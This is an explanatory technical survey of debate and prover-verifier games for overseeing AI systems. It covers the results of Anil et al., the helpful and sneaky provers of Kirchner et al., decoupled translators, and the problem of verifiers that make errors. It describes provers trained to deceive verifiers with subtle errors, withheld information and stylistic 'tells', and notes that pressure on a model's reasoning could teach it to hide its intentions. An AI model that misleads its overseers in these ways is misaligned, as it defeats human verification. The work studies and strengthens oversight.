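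Alice may also have to find the argument. In one version of the protocol, she writes a proposed solution, such as a research plan with a justification, and then runs the program that checks it. Her honest strategy is efficient only if she already has the solution. This version covers problems whose solutions people could verify by reading a polynomial-length argument, so it stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

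Barnes and Christiano had also noted that if the computing budget is large enough to check every step, a debate may be unnecessary. Both debaters could write out complete proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws. Doubly-efficient debate still has an advantage, because nobody has to trust that model. A person settles the disputed step, and Bob has an incentive to dispute the right one.

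The main obstacle is keeping the debaters' work manageable, not the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) again assume debaters with unlimited computing power and show that a judge can settle a dispute about a circuit with a million logic gates by reading about 23 bits.

One obvious way to do so is to expand only the part in dispute. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system whose own reasoning is short but too advanced for people to judge. Suppose the reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each must be expanded into another 1,000 before a person can follow it. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If Alice writes only the top level and then expands the one step Bob disputes, she writes 2,000.

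The saving disappears if Alice fills the top level with claims that neither debater can evaluate, exactly one of which is false. She can do this with little computation, as the primality example shows, and Bob would have to expand all 1,000 claims to be sure of finding the false one. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, addresses this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one.

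## Who commits first in a prover-verifier game (2021)

In debate, the designers fix the judge's behavior before the debaters start. Irving and colleagues trained their digit-reading judge in advance and then kept it fixed, and the theorems about debate specify the judge's procedure. Anil and colleagues wanted the judge to learn its own procedure, so their verifier starts with no way to check a proof and has to develop one while the prover learns to persuade it. The verifier therefore has its own strategy, and the outcome depends heavily on which network commits first.

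### Allies on true claims, opponents on false ones

The game is about a yes-or-no question. Write $f(x)=1$ if "yes" is the right answer for the input $x$, and $f(x)=0$ if it isn't. The prover reads $x$ and sends a single message $m$. The verifier reads both and reports $v(x,m)$, the probability it gives to "yes". Each player wants to minimise its average loss over the inputs. On a single input, the losses are:

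$$\text{prover: } -\log v(x,m), \qquad \text{verifier: } \begin{cases} -\log v(x,m) & \text{if } f(x)=1,\\ -\log\,(1-v(x,m)) & \text{if } f(x)=0. \end{cases}$$

The logarithms here are natural. The prover's loss does not depend on $f(x)$, because the prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth.

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and the claim is true, both players lose 0.11. If the claim is false, the prover still loses 0.11 but the verifier loses 2.30. The players' interests therefore match on true claims and conflict on false ones. The game is not zero-sum, so von Neumann's theorem does not guarantee the same result whichever player commits first.

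One example is the claim that a number $x$ is composite, meaning that it has a factor other than 1 and itself. The prover can find factors. The verifier can check one division that the prover proposes, but learns nothing from the number alone. A good rule for the verifier is to say "yes" only if the message is a number between 2 and $x-1$ that divides $x$ exactly. The prover can send 7 for 91, but no message works for 97, which is prime.

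This rule is complete and sound without error, as Anil and colleagues require. They express this standard through recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Perfect recall must be possible with the right prover, and perfect precision must be guaranteed with any prover. If an unhelpful prover sends 50 as a factor of 91, the verifier rejects a true claim, but neither requirement is broken.

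The prover has no honest way to play when the answer is "no", because its loss always trains it towards "yes". Honesty in this game is therefore a property of the verifier's verdict, and a protocol succeeds if that verdict is correct, even though the prover would have misled the verifier given the chance.

In the formal model, the verifier can mix a set of basic rules in any proportions, and at least one of these rules is complete and sound. The theorems assume that a checkable proof exists and concern whether the players will use it. With one message and no reply, the format corresponds to the proofs that define NP.

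### Eight orderings

Before a verdict, the prover chooses its weights, the verifier chooses its weights, and the instance (the particular input and its right answer) appears. These events can occur in six orders, and the players can also choose simultaneously, either before or after the instance appears, which makes eight cases. For each case, Anil and colleagues ask whether reaching an equilibrium is "necessary" for having found a complete and sound protocol, meaning that every such protocol is an equilibrium, and whether it is "sufficient", meaning that every equilibrium is such a protocol.

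| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
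| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood the zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

The solution concept is Nash equilibrium when the players commit to their strategies simultaneously, and Stackelberg equilibrium when one commits first, with that player as leader. The order of commitment is separate from the order in which the players take turns. Since the model assumes that a good protocol is available, "necessary" amounts to existence and "sufficient" to uniqueness.

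### A verifier that knows the question

In four of the eight orderings, the verifier sees the instance before choosing its rule. If it knows the only question will be about 91, the rule "always say yes" has zero loss. A verifier with this rule has not learned to check factors and would also say "yes" to 97.

The verifier can reach this outcome without being clever, because an equilibrium requires the best available rule, and for any single question one of the two constant rules is among the best. Likewise, in the debate about primes, a program for one particular number could contain its secret factor. A rule has to involve checking only if it must work for many inputs that the verifier has not yet seen.

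The "no" entries under "necessary" seem too strong for these four orderings. On a known instance, a complete and sound protocol also gives the verifier zero loss, so it ties with the constant rule and is still an equilibrium by the usual definition. The "no" entries under "sufficient" are right, and they alone make these orderings useless, because the players have no reason to pick the protocol over the constant rule.

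### Why it helps if the verifier leads

Now let the verifier commit to a rule before the instance appears. The prover wants "yes" on every input, so for each $x$ its best reply is the message that makes $v(x,m)$ as large as possible. Write $\bar v(x) = \max_m v(x,m)$ for the probability of "yes" that this message achieves, and $P(x) > 0$ for the probability of the input. A verifier that foresees the prover's reply has an expected loss of

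$$L(v) = \sum_{x:\,f(x)=1} P(x)\,\big[-\log \bar v(x)\big] \;+\; \sum_{x:\,f(x)=0} P(x)\,\big[-\log\,(1-\bar v(x))\big].$$

The theorem follows in four steps:

1. No term in the sum is negative. The total is zero only if $\bar v(x)=1$ for every true claim, which is completeness, and $\bar v(x)=0$ for every false one, which is soundness.
2. By assumption, the verifier has at least one complete and sound rule available. The lowest loss it can reach is therefore zero.
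3. A leader commits to a rule with the lowest loss, so every equilibrium rule is complete and sound. This is sufficiency.
4. Any complete and sound rule has zero loss, so the verifier cannot improve on it. Paired with a prover that sends a valid proof whenever there is one, it forms an equilibrium. This is necessity.

Suppose the verifier considers a careless version of the factor rule that also accepts 1. Since 1 divides every number, the prover would send 1 for every prime. The verifier foresees this and excludes 1 before it commits. Because the prover would exploit any weakness, the verifier chooses a sound rule. When the claim is true, the same prover reliably sends a valid factor, because that gets it a "yes".

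If the prover's weights can encode the best message for every input, it doesn't matter whether the prover chooses them before or after the instance appears. A more limited prover that chooses its weights first might be able to fool the verifier on one prime only by failing to prove that some other number is composite. It might then not exploit the weakness, and the verifier could keep an unsound rule without penalty. A prover that chooses after seeing the instance doesn't face this trade-off.

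The logarithm also makes the prover's average loss infinite when the verifier is sound, because a sound verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero on false claims and $-\log 0$ is infinite. This happens whatever the prover sends, so the average loss is the same for valid proofs and nonsense. The mathematical argument therefore has to compare messages separately for each input. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues avoid the infinite loss with label smoothing, a training technique that keeps the verifier's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

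The theorem requires zero error, but most interactive proofs allow some, and Hammond and Adam-Day later gave a counterexample to the equivalence for protocols that do. Under the theorem's assumptions, every verifier-leading equilibrium produces the right verdict on every input, so the equilibrium verdict is unique. The theorem doesn't make any strategy dominant for the prover. For example, a valid factor is the best reply to a verifier that checks factors, but it is useless against one that accepts only a password.

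### Why a Nash equilibrium is not enough

If both players choose strategies at the same time and the instance comes later, the factor rule is still an equilibrium, because the verifier's loss is already zero and the prover gets its "yes" on composite numbers and cannot get one on primes. Every verifier-leading equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol, so it is also a Nash equilibrium.

The converse fails. Suppose half the numbers are composite, the prover sends 1 whatever the number is, and the verifier ignores the message and always reports 50 percent. Both players lose $\log 2$, about 0.69. The verifier can't do better alone because a message that is always 1 carries no information, and the prover can't because the verifier ignores its message. This is another babbling equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium with an accuracy of one half. Anil and colleagues call it the coordination problem,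 since neither player can adopt a protocol unilaterally.

A protocol can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the prover proves only some of what it could. Suppose half the composite numbers in the example have a factor below 1,000. The prover sends that factor when there is one and 1 otherwise, and the verifier accepts valid factors below 1,000 and treats every other message as a 1. Three-quarters of the numbers produce a 1, and a third of those are composite, so the verifier reports a one-third chance that each is composite. Accepting larger factors wouldn't change the verifier's results, because it never receives any. The prover gains nothing by sending one, because the verifier would treat it as a 1. Chen and colleagues' NEXP protocol had a bad Nash equilibrium for the same reason.

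If the verifier commits first, neither of these pairs is an equilibrium, because the verifier can commit to checking every factor. The prover will then start sending factors, and the verifier's loss falls to zero.

### A prover that leads prefers to say nothing

If the prover commits first, the verifier can study a fixed prover before deciding how far to trust it. The prover's strategy can already account for the verifier's response, so this order may be less safe than it sounds.

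Suppose again that half the claims are true and that the verifier can learn nothing from the input alone. After each message, the verifier's best reply is to report the true share of "yes" cases among the inputs that produce that message. Call this share $q$. If all messages are uninformative, $q$ is always 1/2 and the prover loses $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose instead that the prover uses two messages, one that leaves the verifier 99 percent sure of "yes" and one that leaves it 99 percent sure of "no". Each occurs half the time, so the prover's average loss is

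$$\tfrac12(-\log 0.99) + \tfrac12(-\log 0.01) \approx \tfrac12(0.01 + 4.61) = 2.31.$$

The same calculation for other degrees of confidence gives:

| Verifier's confidence after the message | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 2.31 | 0.06 |

Everything the verifier learns costs the prover something. Informative messages help the prover on true claims, where its loss can fall by at most 0.69, but they hurt it on false ones, where its loss can grow without limit. In general, $q$ averages 1/2 across messages however the prover chooses them, and $-\log$ is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality

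$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}[q] \;=\; \log 2,$$

with equality only if $q$ never moves from 1/2. The best commitment for the prover is to reveal nothing.

Anil and colleagues name this failure "flood the zone", after a media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true. Their proof uses an example in which the input is a single bit, and the prover can either reveal the bit or send the same message whatever its value. The uninformative prover's loss is 1, using base-2 logarithms. If the prover reveals the bit, the verifier becomes certain and the prover's loss is infinite, so the good protocol isn't an equilibrium.

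The babbling pair was already an equilibrium when the players chose simultaneously, but that was because neither could establish a working protocol without the other's cooperation. Here the prover could establish one on its own, since the verifier would follow, but it chooses not to.

Economists have studied senders who commit to a way of revealing information. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, describe a politician whose expected payoff is a concave function of a bureaucrat's beliefs. If the politician and the bureaucrat start with the same beliefs, no experiment can benefit the politician on average. The prover's payoff, $\log q$, is also concave, so the same result applies to the prover.

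Replacing the logarithm with another payoff would not necessarily fix the problem. With other payoffs, a sender can gain from informing its audience, but the information needn't help the verifier. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows that a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present can raise the conviction rate even when the judge is perfectly rational. Suppose 40 percent of claims are true, the verifier must answer "yes" or "no", and the prover wants as many "yes" answers as possible. Without information, the verifier always says "no" and is right 60 percent of the time. A prover that commits first can send the message "plausible" for every true claim and for just under two-thirds of the false ones. Slightly more than half of the "plausible" claims are then true, so the verifier accepts them all. It now says "yes" about 80 percent of the time but is still right only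 about 60 percent of the time.

### Learning over an erasure channel

An equilibrium is only useful if training can find it. Anil and colleagues analyse whether training can do so in a problem small enough to solve by hand, which they call the binary erasure channel. In information theory, a binary erasure channel either delivers a bit correctly or loses it.

The input is a bit $x$, and the prover's goal is to get the verifier to answer 1. The verifier sees only a token from the prover. The prover can send token 1 only if $x=1$ and token 0 only if $x=0$. It can send any of the remaining tokens, called erasures, in either case. Token 1 therefore proves that $x=1$. In the ideal protocol, the prover sends token 1 whenever $x=1$, and the verifier answers 1 if and only if it receives that token.

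Treat all the erasures as a single token, since they work in the same way. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when $x=1$, and $b$ the probability that it sends token 0 when $x=0$. If both inputs are equally common, the share of erasures that come from $x=1$ is

$$q = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}.$$

A well-trained verifier gives "yes" this probability when it receives an erasure. Suppose training starts at $a=b=0.5$, so $q=0.5$. When $x=1$, the prover learns to send token 1 more often, because token 1 always gets a "yes" and an erasure gets one only half the time. When $x=0$, token 0 always gets a "no", so the prover switches to erasures. Both changes make an erasure stronger evidence that $x=0$, so $q$ falls to 0.11 at $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, and to about 0.01 at $a=0.99$ and $b=0.05$. In the end, the prover sends token 1 whenever it can, and the verifier rejects everything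 else.

Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this outcome when both networks train together. Every permitted token must have some chance of being sent when training begins, and the proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. They also add a little smoothing to the verifier's loss, which keeps its final probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. The starting condition avoids the coordination problem because the verifier can discover that token 1 always means 1, as long as that token turns up occasionally. On a harder task, the verifier would have to learn which messages are impossible to fake.

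When the prover leads, training drives $a$ down instead of up. The prover now accounts for the verifier's response, so it treats $q$ as a function of its own choices. With $b=0$ and no smoothing, its average loss is 0.69 at $a=0$, 0.82 at $a=0.5$ and 1.32 at $a=0.9$. Using token 1 more often makes erasures less convincing, and the prover loses more on the erasures than it gains from sending token 1. In the proof by Anil and colleagues, the gradient for $a$ has the opposite sign from its sign in simultaneous training, while $b$ falls in both cases, so the prover ends up sending only erasures.

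In both proofs, the verifier keeps adapting to the prover, but the prover anticipates this in only one of them. A short-sighted prover sends proofs because they work against the current verifier, which teaches the verifier to distrust everything else. A far-sighted prover foresees this and withholds the proofs. For the two verifier-leading orderings, Anil and colleagues show only local convergence, meaning that training reaches the good equilibrium if it starts nearby.

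### Attacking a frozen verifier

The experiments use two small tasks. One is the erasure channel with 16 tokens and simple neural networks. The other is FindThePlus, in which each image is a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign three squares wide. The prover sees the whole image and argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the image, and it can use a list of 32 numbers from the prover to decide where to look.

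Because true Stackelberg training often takes a lot of computation, Anil and colleagues instead seek a Nash equilibrium by letting the networks take turns updating, then check whether the result is also a verifier-leading equilibrium. The verifier's accuracy during training can't show this, because the prover may have a "tell", an accidental feature of its messages that differs between true and false claims. A verifier that relies on the tell will score well without checking anything.

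So they freeze the verifier and attack it in two ways. First, they keep training the prover against the frozen verifier, for 500 more steps in the erasure channel. Then they drop the prover's network and use a powerful optimiser, L-BFGS, to search for the most convincing message for each input. These attacks correspond to the two good orderings in the table. In the first, the prover chooses before it sees the instance, and in the second it chooses afterward.

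For comparison, they also train pairs of networks collaboratively, rewarding the prover as well as the verifier for correct answers. The results were:

| Task | Training | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, retrained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erasure channel | Collaborative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
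| FindThePlus | Prover-verifier game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| FindThePlus | Collaborative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper labels the figures for false claims "precision" but also calls them "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Only specificity fits the numbers, because a precision of zero would mean that every "yes" was wrong, which is impossible for a verifier that accepts all the true claims.

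The collaborative verifier fails completely because it was never trained with a prover that had an incentive to mislead it. During training, any message that meant "yes" was reliable, so the verifier gained nothing by checking. Once the prover's goal changes, it can send the same message for false claims.

In FindThePlus, the networks learned a protocol that people can follow. When the image contains a blue plus, the prover sends its location, and the verifier checks there and outputs "yes". When the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and the verifier checks there and outputs "no". As the theory predicts, the prover still sends misleading locations, but they no longer mislead the verifier.

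Training needed some help, so in FindThePlus the researchers first trained the prover to classify the images itself, until it was about 80 percent accurate, so that its early messages would contain something useful. This makes the verifier less likely to start ignoring the prover, which is how the coordination problem would show up in practice. Longer pretraining made the results worse. The researchers also gave the prover extra updates whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 percent.

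The scores are also best cases. In the erasure channel, the researchers kept training until the frozen verifier passed the test, so the perfect score shows that training can reach a sound protocol, but not how often it does. In FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers report the best of four runs, at the point where the verifier did best against optimised messages. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment could have produced a much weaker verifier.

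Both tasks are far simpler than questions that would require a prover. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, note that this early work covered only yes-or-no tasks, in which the prover's sole aim was a convincing proof of "yes". The attacks also cannot establish soundness, which requires that no message can fool the verifier. A failed search shows only that the optimiser did not find such a message, and Anil and colleagues accept that hard-to-find false proofs may exist. One could try every possible message with 16 tokens, but not with a list of 32 numbers.

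## The verifier-leading definition with language models, and where it fails (2024 to 2026)

The verifier in FindThePlus only had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus. A language model working on an open question must find and defend an answer, and its verifier must judge the defence. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adapted the game to this setting, using school mathematics problems. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that a weaker model or a person in a hurry can tell are right or wrong. They let the verifier lead because Anil and colleagues had shown that this order has only good equilibria, but that result fails if the verifier can make mistakes.

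### One prover to help and one to deceive

For a problem $x$, the prover writes a solution $z$ with some working and a final answer, and the verifier gives it a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. The researchers know the right answer. One language model plays two provers, and its instructions specify its role. Both provers should write convincing solutions, but the helpful prover $h$ should give right answers and the sneaky prover $s$ wrong ones.

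Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The verifier's loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,l(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))) + l(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\,\big],$$

where $l$ is zero if the score equals $c$ and positive otherwise. The prover's reward $r(v,q)$ depends on the score and on whether the answer suits the role. If it does (a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover), $q=1$, and otherwise $q=0$. The reward has to meet two conditions:

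$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \;\text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \;\text{ if } v_1 > v_2.$$

For instance, the prover could earn $1+v$ for an answer that suits its role and nothing for one that doesn't.

In the 2021 game, the prover always argued for "yes", so it had no honest way to play when the answer was "no". The helpful prover does have one, and the first condition makes a wrong answer strictly dominated, because any right answer earns more than any wrong one, whatever the verifier does. This incentive comes from the answer key that the researchers use to calculate the reward, while the verifier influences how the prover explains its answer.

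One of the problems is to find how many glasses of lemonade Alex has left after making 120 and selling 60 percent of them. The answer is 48. Suppose the prover can write four solutions: a clear one that reaches 48, a cryptic one that reaches 48, an obviously wrong one, and a cryptic wrong one. The verifier can't tell the two cryptic solutions apart, so it has to give them the same score. If that score is above zero, the sneaky prover sends the cryptic wrong solution and the verifier makes an error. If the score is zero, the helpful prover sends the clear solution and the verifier makes no error.

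A verifier that leads therefore rejects any solution it cannot follow, including some correct ones, and the helpful prover's best response is to write clearly. This strictness does not increase the verifier's loss, which counts only the solutions that the two provers choose to send.

### What the theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues call a protocol complete if the helpful prover answers every problem correctly and always scores 1. It is sound if every solution with a wrong answer scores 0, whichever prover in the permitted family writes it. They prove that the strategies form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when the protocol is complete and sound.

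One direction of the proof is short. If the protocol is complete and sound, the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful prover earns $r(1,1)$, the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns $r(0,1)$ and cannot do better, because every wrong answer scores zero and a right answer would earn less.

For the other direction, suppose the strategies form an equilibrium. The verifier could have reached a loss of zero, so as leader it does.

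1. The helpful prover never gives a wrong answer, since a right one would pay more.
2. Its solutions must then score 1, or the verifier would have a loss.
3. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover would send it, and the verifier would again have a loss. So every wrong solution scores zero.

This is a uniqueness claim, because in every such equilibrium the helpful prover answers correctly and the verifier judges correctly. It depends on strong assumptions. The provers can use any function from problems to solutions, so the sneaky prover finds every flaw that would get past the verifier. Each problem must have at least one right and one wrong solution. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. The lemonade example meets this assumption because the clear solution differs from every wrong one in a way the verifier can detect. The theorem does not apply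 to a problem where every correct solution looks to the verifier like some wrong one, because the verifier cannot reach zero loss on it.

"Correct" refers only to the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out counts as correct, so even a perfect equilibrium would not guarantee sound reasoning.

### Training against earlier provers

Kirchner and colleagues train the models in rounds. In each round, they first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it with reinforcement learning. Before the next round, they reset both models to their starting weights and keep only the accumulated solutions.

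Within a round, the prover is a follower because it adapts to a fixed verifier, but the verifier is less clearly a leader. A Stackelberg leader chooses its rule by predicting how the follower will respond to it, whereas this verifier is trained on responses to earlier verifiers. If a new rule blocks every known trick but makes another possible, the new trick appears only in the next round. The researchers claim only that such training can find an approximate local equilibrium, and they have no guarantee that it does so efficiently.

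The researchers also had to depart from the theorem's reward. A version that followed it closely gave the prover the verifier's score if the answer suited the prover's role, and a fixed penalty of −2 if it didn't. Under this reward, the amount of training the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not consistently increase from round to round. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. This is the same problem as the "tell" in the 2021 experiments.

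The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. For a solution above the average, the reward is the difference between its score and the average, and it is positive if the answer suits the prover's role and negative if it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a right answer that scores slightly below the average, but −0.2 for a wrong answer that scores 0.2 above it. This breaks the theorem's first condition, under which the helpful prover always gets a higher reward for right answers.

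The change did keep the two styles closer together. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which prover had written a solution, but in the last round it did little better than chance. The comparison may understate how well the theorem's own reward works, though, because the researchers did not tune its settings as carefully.

### School mathematics in 2024

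The results come from 2024 models solving easy problems with known answers. The provers and verifiers were all from the GPT-4 family, and the researchers reported only the verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's. The researchers trained the models on a standard set of school problems and about 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | What happened |
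|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover took longer to succeed |
| Equal | The provers were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have helped at both extremes.

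For comparison, they rewarded another prover only for right answers. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, and they call the helpful prover's lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the accuracy at 80 percent for the prover rewarded only for right answers and 60 percent for the helpful one. But the more accurate prover began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote solutions that were largely unintelligible.

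In the main human test, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became slower and less accurate on the solutions of the prover that learned only from right answers. On the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover solved more problems than the model had before training, and its solutions were about as easy to check.

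The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In one late example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution carefully adds up the rooms, claims that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounds this up to 4 gallons, and correctly splits the resulting cost. The real quotient is 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of such solutions show the same pattern. The average rating for validity rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion of each solution stayed very low.

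People also seemed to get worse at catching these mistakes, but the evidence comes from an earlier ten-person pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Participants saw solutions from the early rounds first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the trend.

To test soundness, the researchers used three rewards to train new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. After the initial round, none of them beat a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three rewards still produced successful attacks on a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. As in the 2021 experiments, failed attacks cannot prove soundness.

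### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model has to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads, so making the text easy to check may make it less useful for finding the answer. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite its reasoning as a clear solution. They also worried that direct pressure on a model's reasoning might teach the model to hide its intentions.

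Kim and Lee turned this suggestion into a game in February 2026. They also objected to the 2024 definition of completeness, which requires the prover to be right about every problem, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the rest. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept a solution whenever its answer is right.

Their game begins with a solver that has learned to answer as accurately as it can and no longer changes. A faithful translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions and is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. A sneaky translator tries to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier's loss is the same as before.

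They prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to three properties: completeness, soundness and faithfulness. Faithfulness follows directly from the reward, because the reward is always higher for keeping the solver's answer than for changing it, whatever score the verifier gives.

A faithful translator isn't always truthful. If the solver wrongly says that Alex has 52 glasses left, the translator has to argue for 52, and a sound verifier rejects the solution. In equilibrium, the verifier therefore separates the solver's right answers from its wrong ones but doesn't correct the wrong ones. The proof assumes that the verifier could classify every solution correctly. A verifier that good would hardly need a translator, but a weaker condition should be enough, as in the lemonade example: for each right answer, the translator must be able to write at least one solution that the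 verifier can distinguish from every wrong solution.

The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 school problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it can't have lost much accuracy. There is little evidence on the more important question of whether its solutions are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

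The 22.3 percent for the ordinary game may also overstate the legibility tax. Its prover had to write the checkable solution without a separate space to reason first, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the difference.

Their training reward also differs from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, the faithful translator earns more by being more convincing, but in training it lost reward for an above-average score when the solver was wrong. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they trained the models on a modified version of the game they had proved a result about.

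### When the verifier can make mistakes

All these theorems require a verifier with zero error, but the most powerful interactive proofs allow some. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that if the verifier can never accept a false claim, an interactive proof can only handle problems in NP, however many messages the players exchange. The same limit applies to any verifier that doesn't randomise. Their own standard only requires the probabilities of rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one to add up to less than 1, since repeating the proof can then reduce both.

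They claim that once the verifier may make errors, a valid proof system need not be a verifier-leading equilibrium, or vice versa, so the 2021 equivalence fails in both directions. In their example, the input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the claim is that it is odd. The prover has three plans, each fixing a message for every input. The verifier can mix three rules. Rule 1 accepts messages 1 and 2, rule 2 accepts messages 0 and 1, and rule 3 accepts everything.

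Suppose the verifier uses rule 1 with probability 5/8 and rule 2 with probability 3/8. It then accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8, and message 3 never. For each plan, the table gives the message and its chance of acceptance:

| Input | Claim | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 0 (3/8) | 0 (3/8) | 0 (3/8) |
| 1 | true | 1 (always) | 1 (always) | 1 (always) |
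| 2 | false | 0 (3/8) | 2 (5/8) | 2 (5/8) |
| 3 | true | 1 (always) | 1 (always) | 3 (never) |

With plan A, the verifier accepts both true claims every time. No available plan gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8. The two errors add up to 5/8, so plan A and this verifier form a valid proof system. But they do not form an equilibrium, because the prover would rather use plan B, which gets input 2 accepted more often and costs nothing elsewhere. If inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability $a$, switching lowers the prover's average loss from

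$$2a\log\tfrac83 \approx 1.96a \quad\text{to}\quad a\log\tfrac83 + a\log\tfrac85 \approx 1.45a.$$

This half of the result is fairly harmless, since the verifier is still sound after the switch. An invalid equilibrium would be more serious, because training might reach it and produce an unreliable verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day claim that this happens in their example when input 3 is common enough. They describe an equilibrium in which the prover uses plan C and the verifier relies heavily on rule 3.

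The published calculation doesn't support this. In it, the verifier sometimes rejects input 1, although all three rules accept message 1. The prover would also gain by switching from plan C to plan B, which gets input 3 accepted every time. With the rules as stated, the verifier does best by using rules 1 and 2 equally often. It then accepts every true claim and half the false ones, which is valid.

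A simpler case shows how an invalid equilibrium can arise. Suppose a verifier must choose between two strategies whose error rates don't depend on what the prover sends. Two percent of inputs are unusual, and these include both true and false claims.

| | Steady verifier | Uneven verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error on usual inputs | 45% | 1% |
| Error on unusual inputs | 45% | 90% |
| Average logarithmic loss | 0.60 | 0.06 |
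| Worst completeness error plus worst soundness error | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A leader that minimises its average loss chooses the uneven verifier, which is invalid. If the steady verifier takes a majority vote over 1,001 independent runs, it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time on each input. The same vote makes the uneven verifier almost certain to be wrong on every unusual input.

### Making the worst case count

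Hammond and Adam-Day repair the definition by changing the losses. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's error rate on the true claim where it does worst, and $\epsilon_s$ its error rate on the false claim where it does worst. In their new game, the players minimise

$$\text{verifier: } \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad \text{prover: } \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s.$$

The players still agree about true claims and disagree about false ones, but the verifier's loss is now the quantity that must stay below 1 in a valid proof system. In the example above, the leader would choose the steady verifier.

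The verifier can also send messages over many rounds, so it can ask questions the prover doesn't expect. This extends the game from NP to PSPACE, as in classical interactive proofs.

They prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, then a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an *approximate* verifier-leading equilibrium, meaning that each player comes within a set tolerance of its lowest possible loss. This tolerance is large. If the best available proof system has a total error of 0.1, the prover's tolerance is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, for a loss that ranges from −1 to 1. So the approximate equilibria are the protocols that are good enough to repeat, and some of them may be far from the best available.

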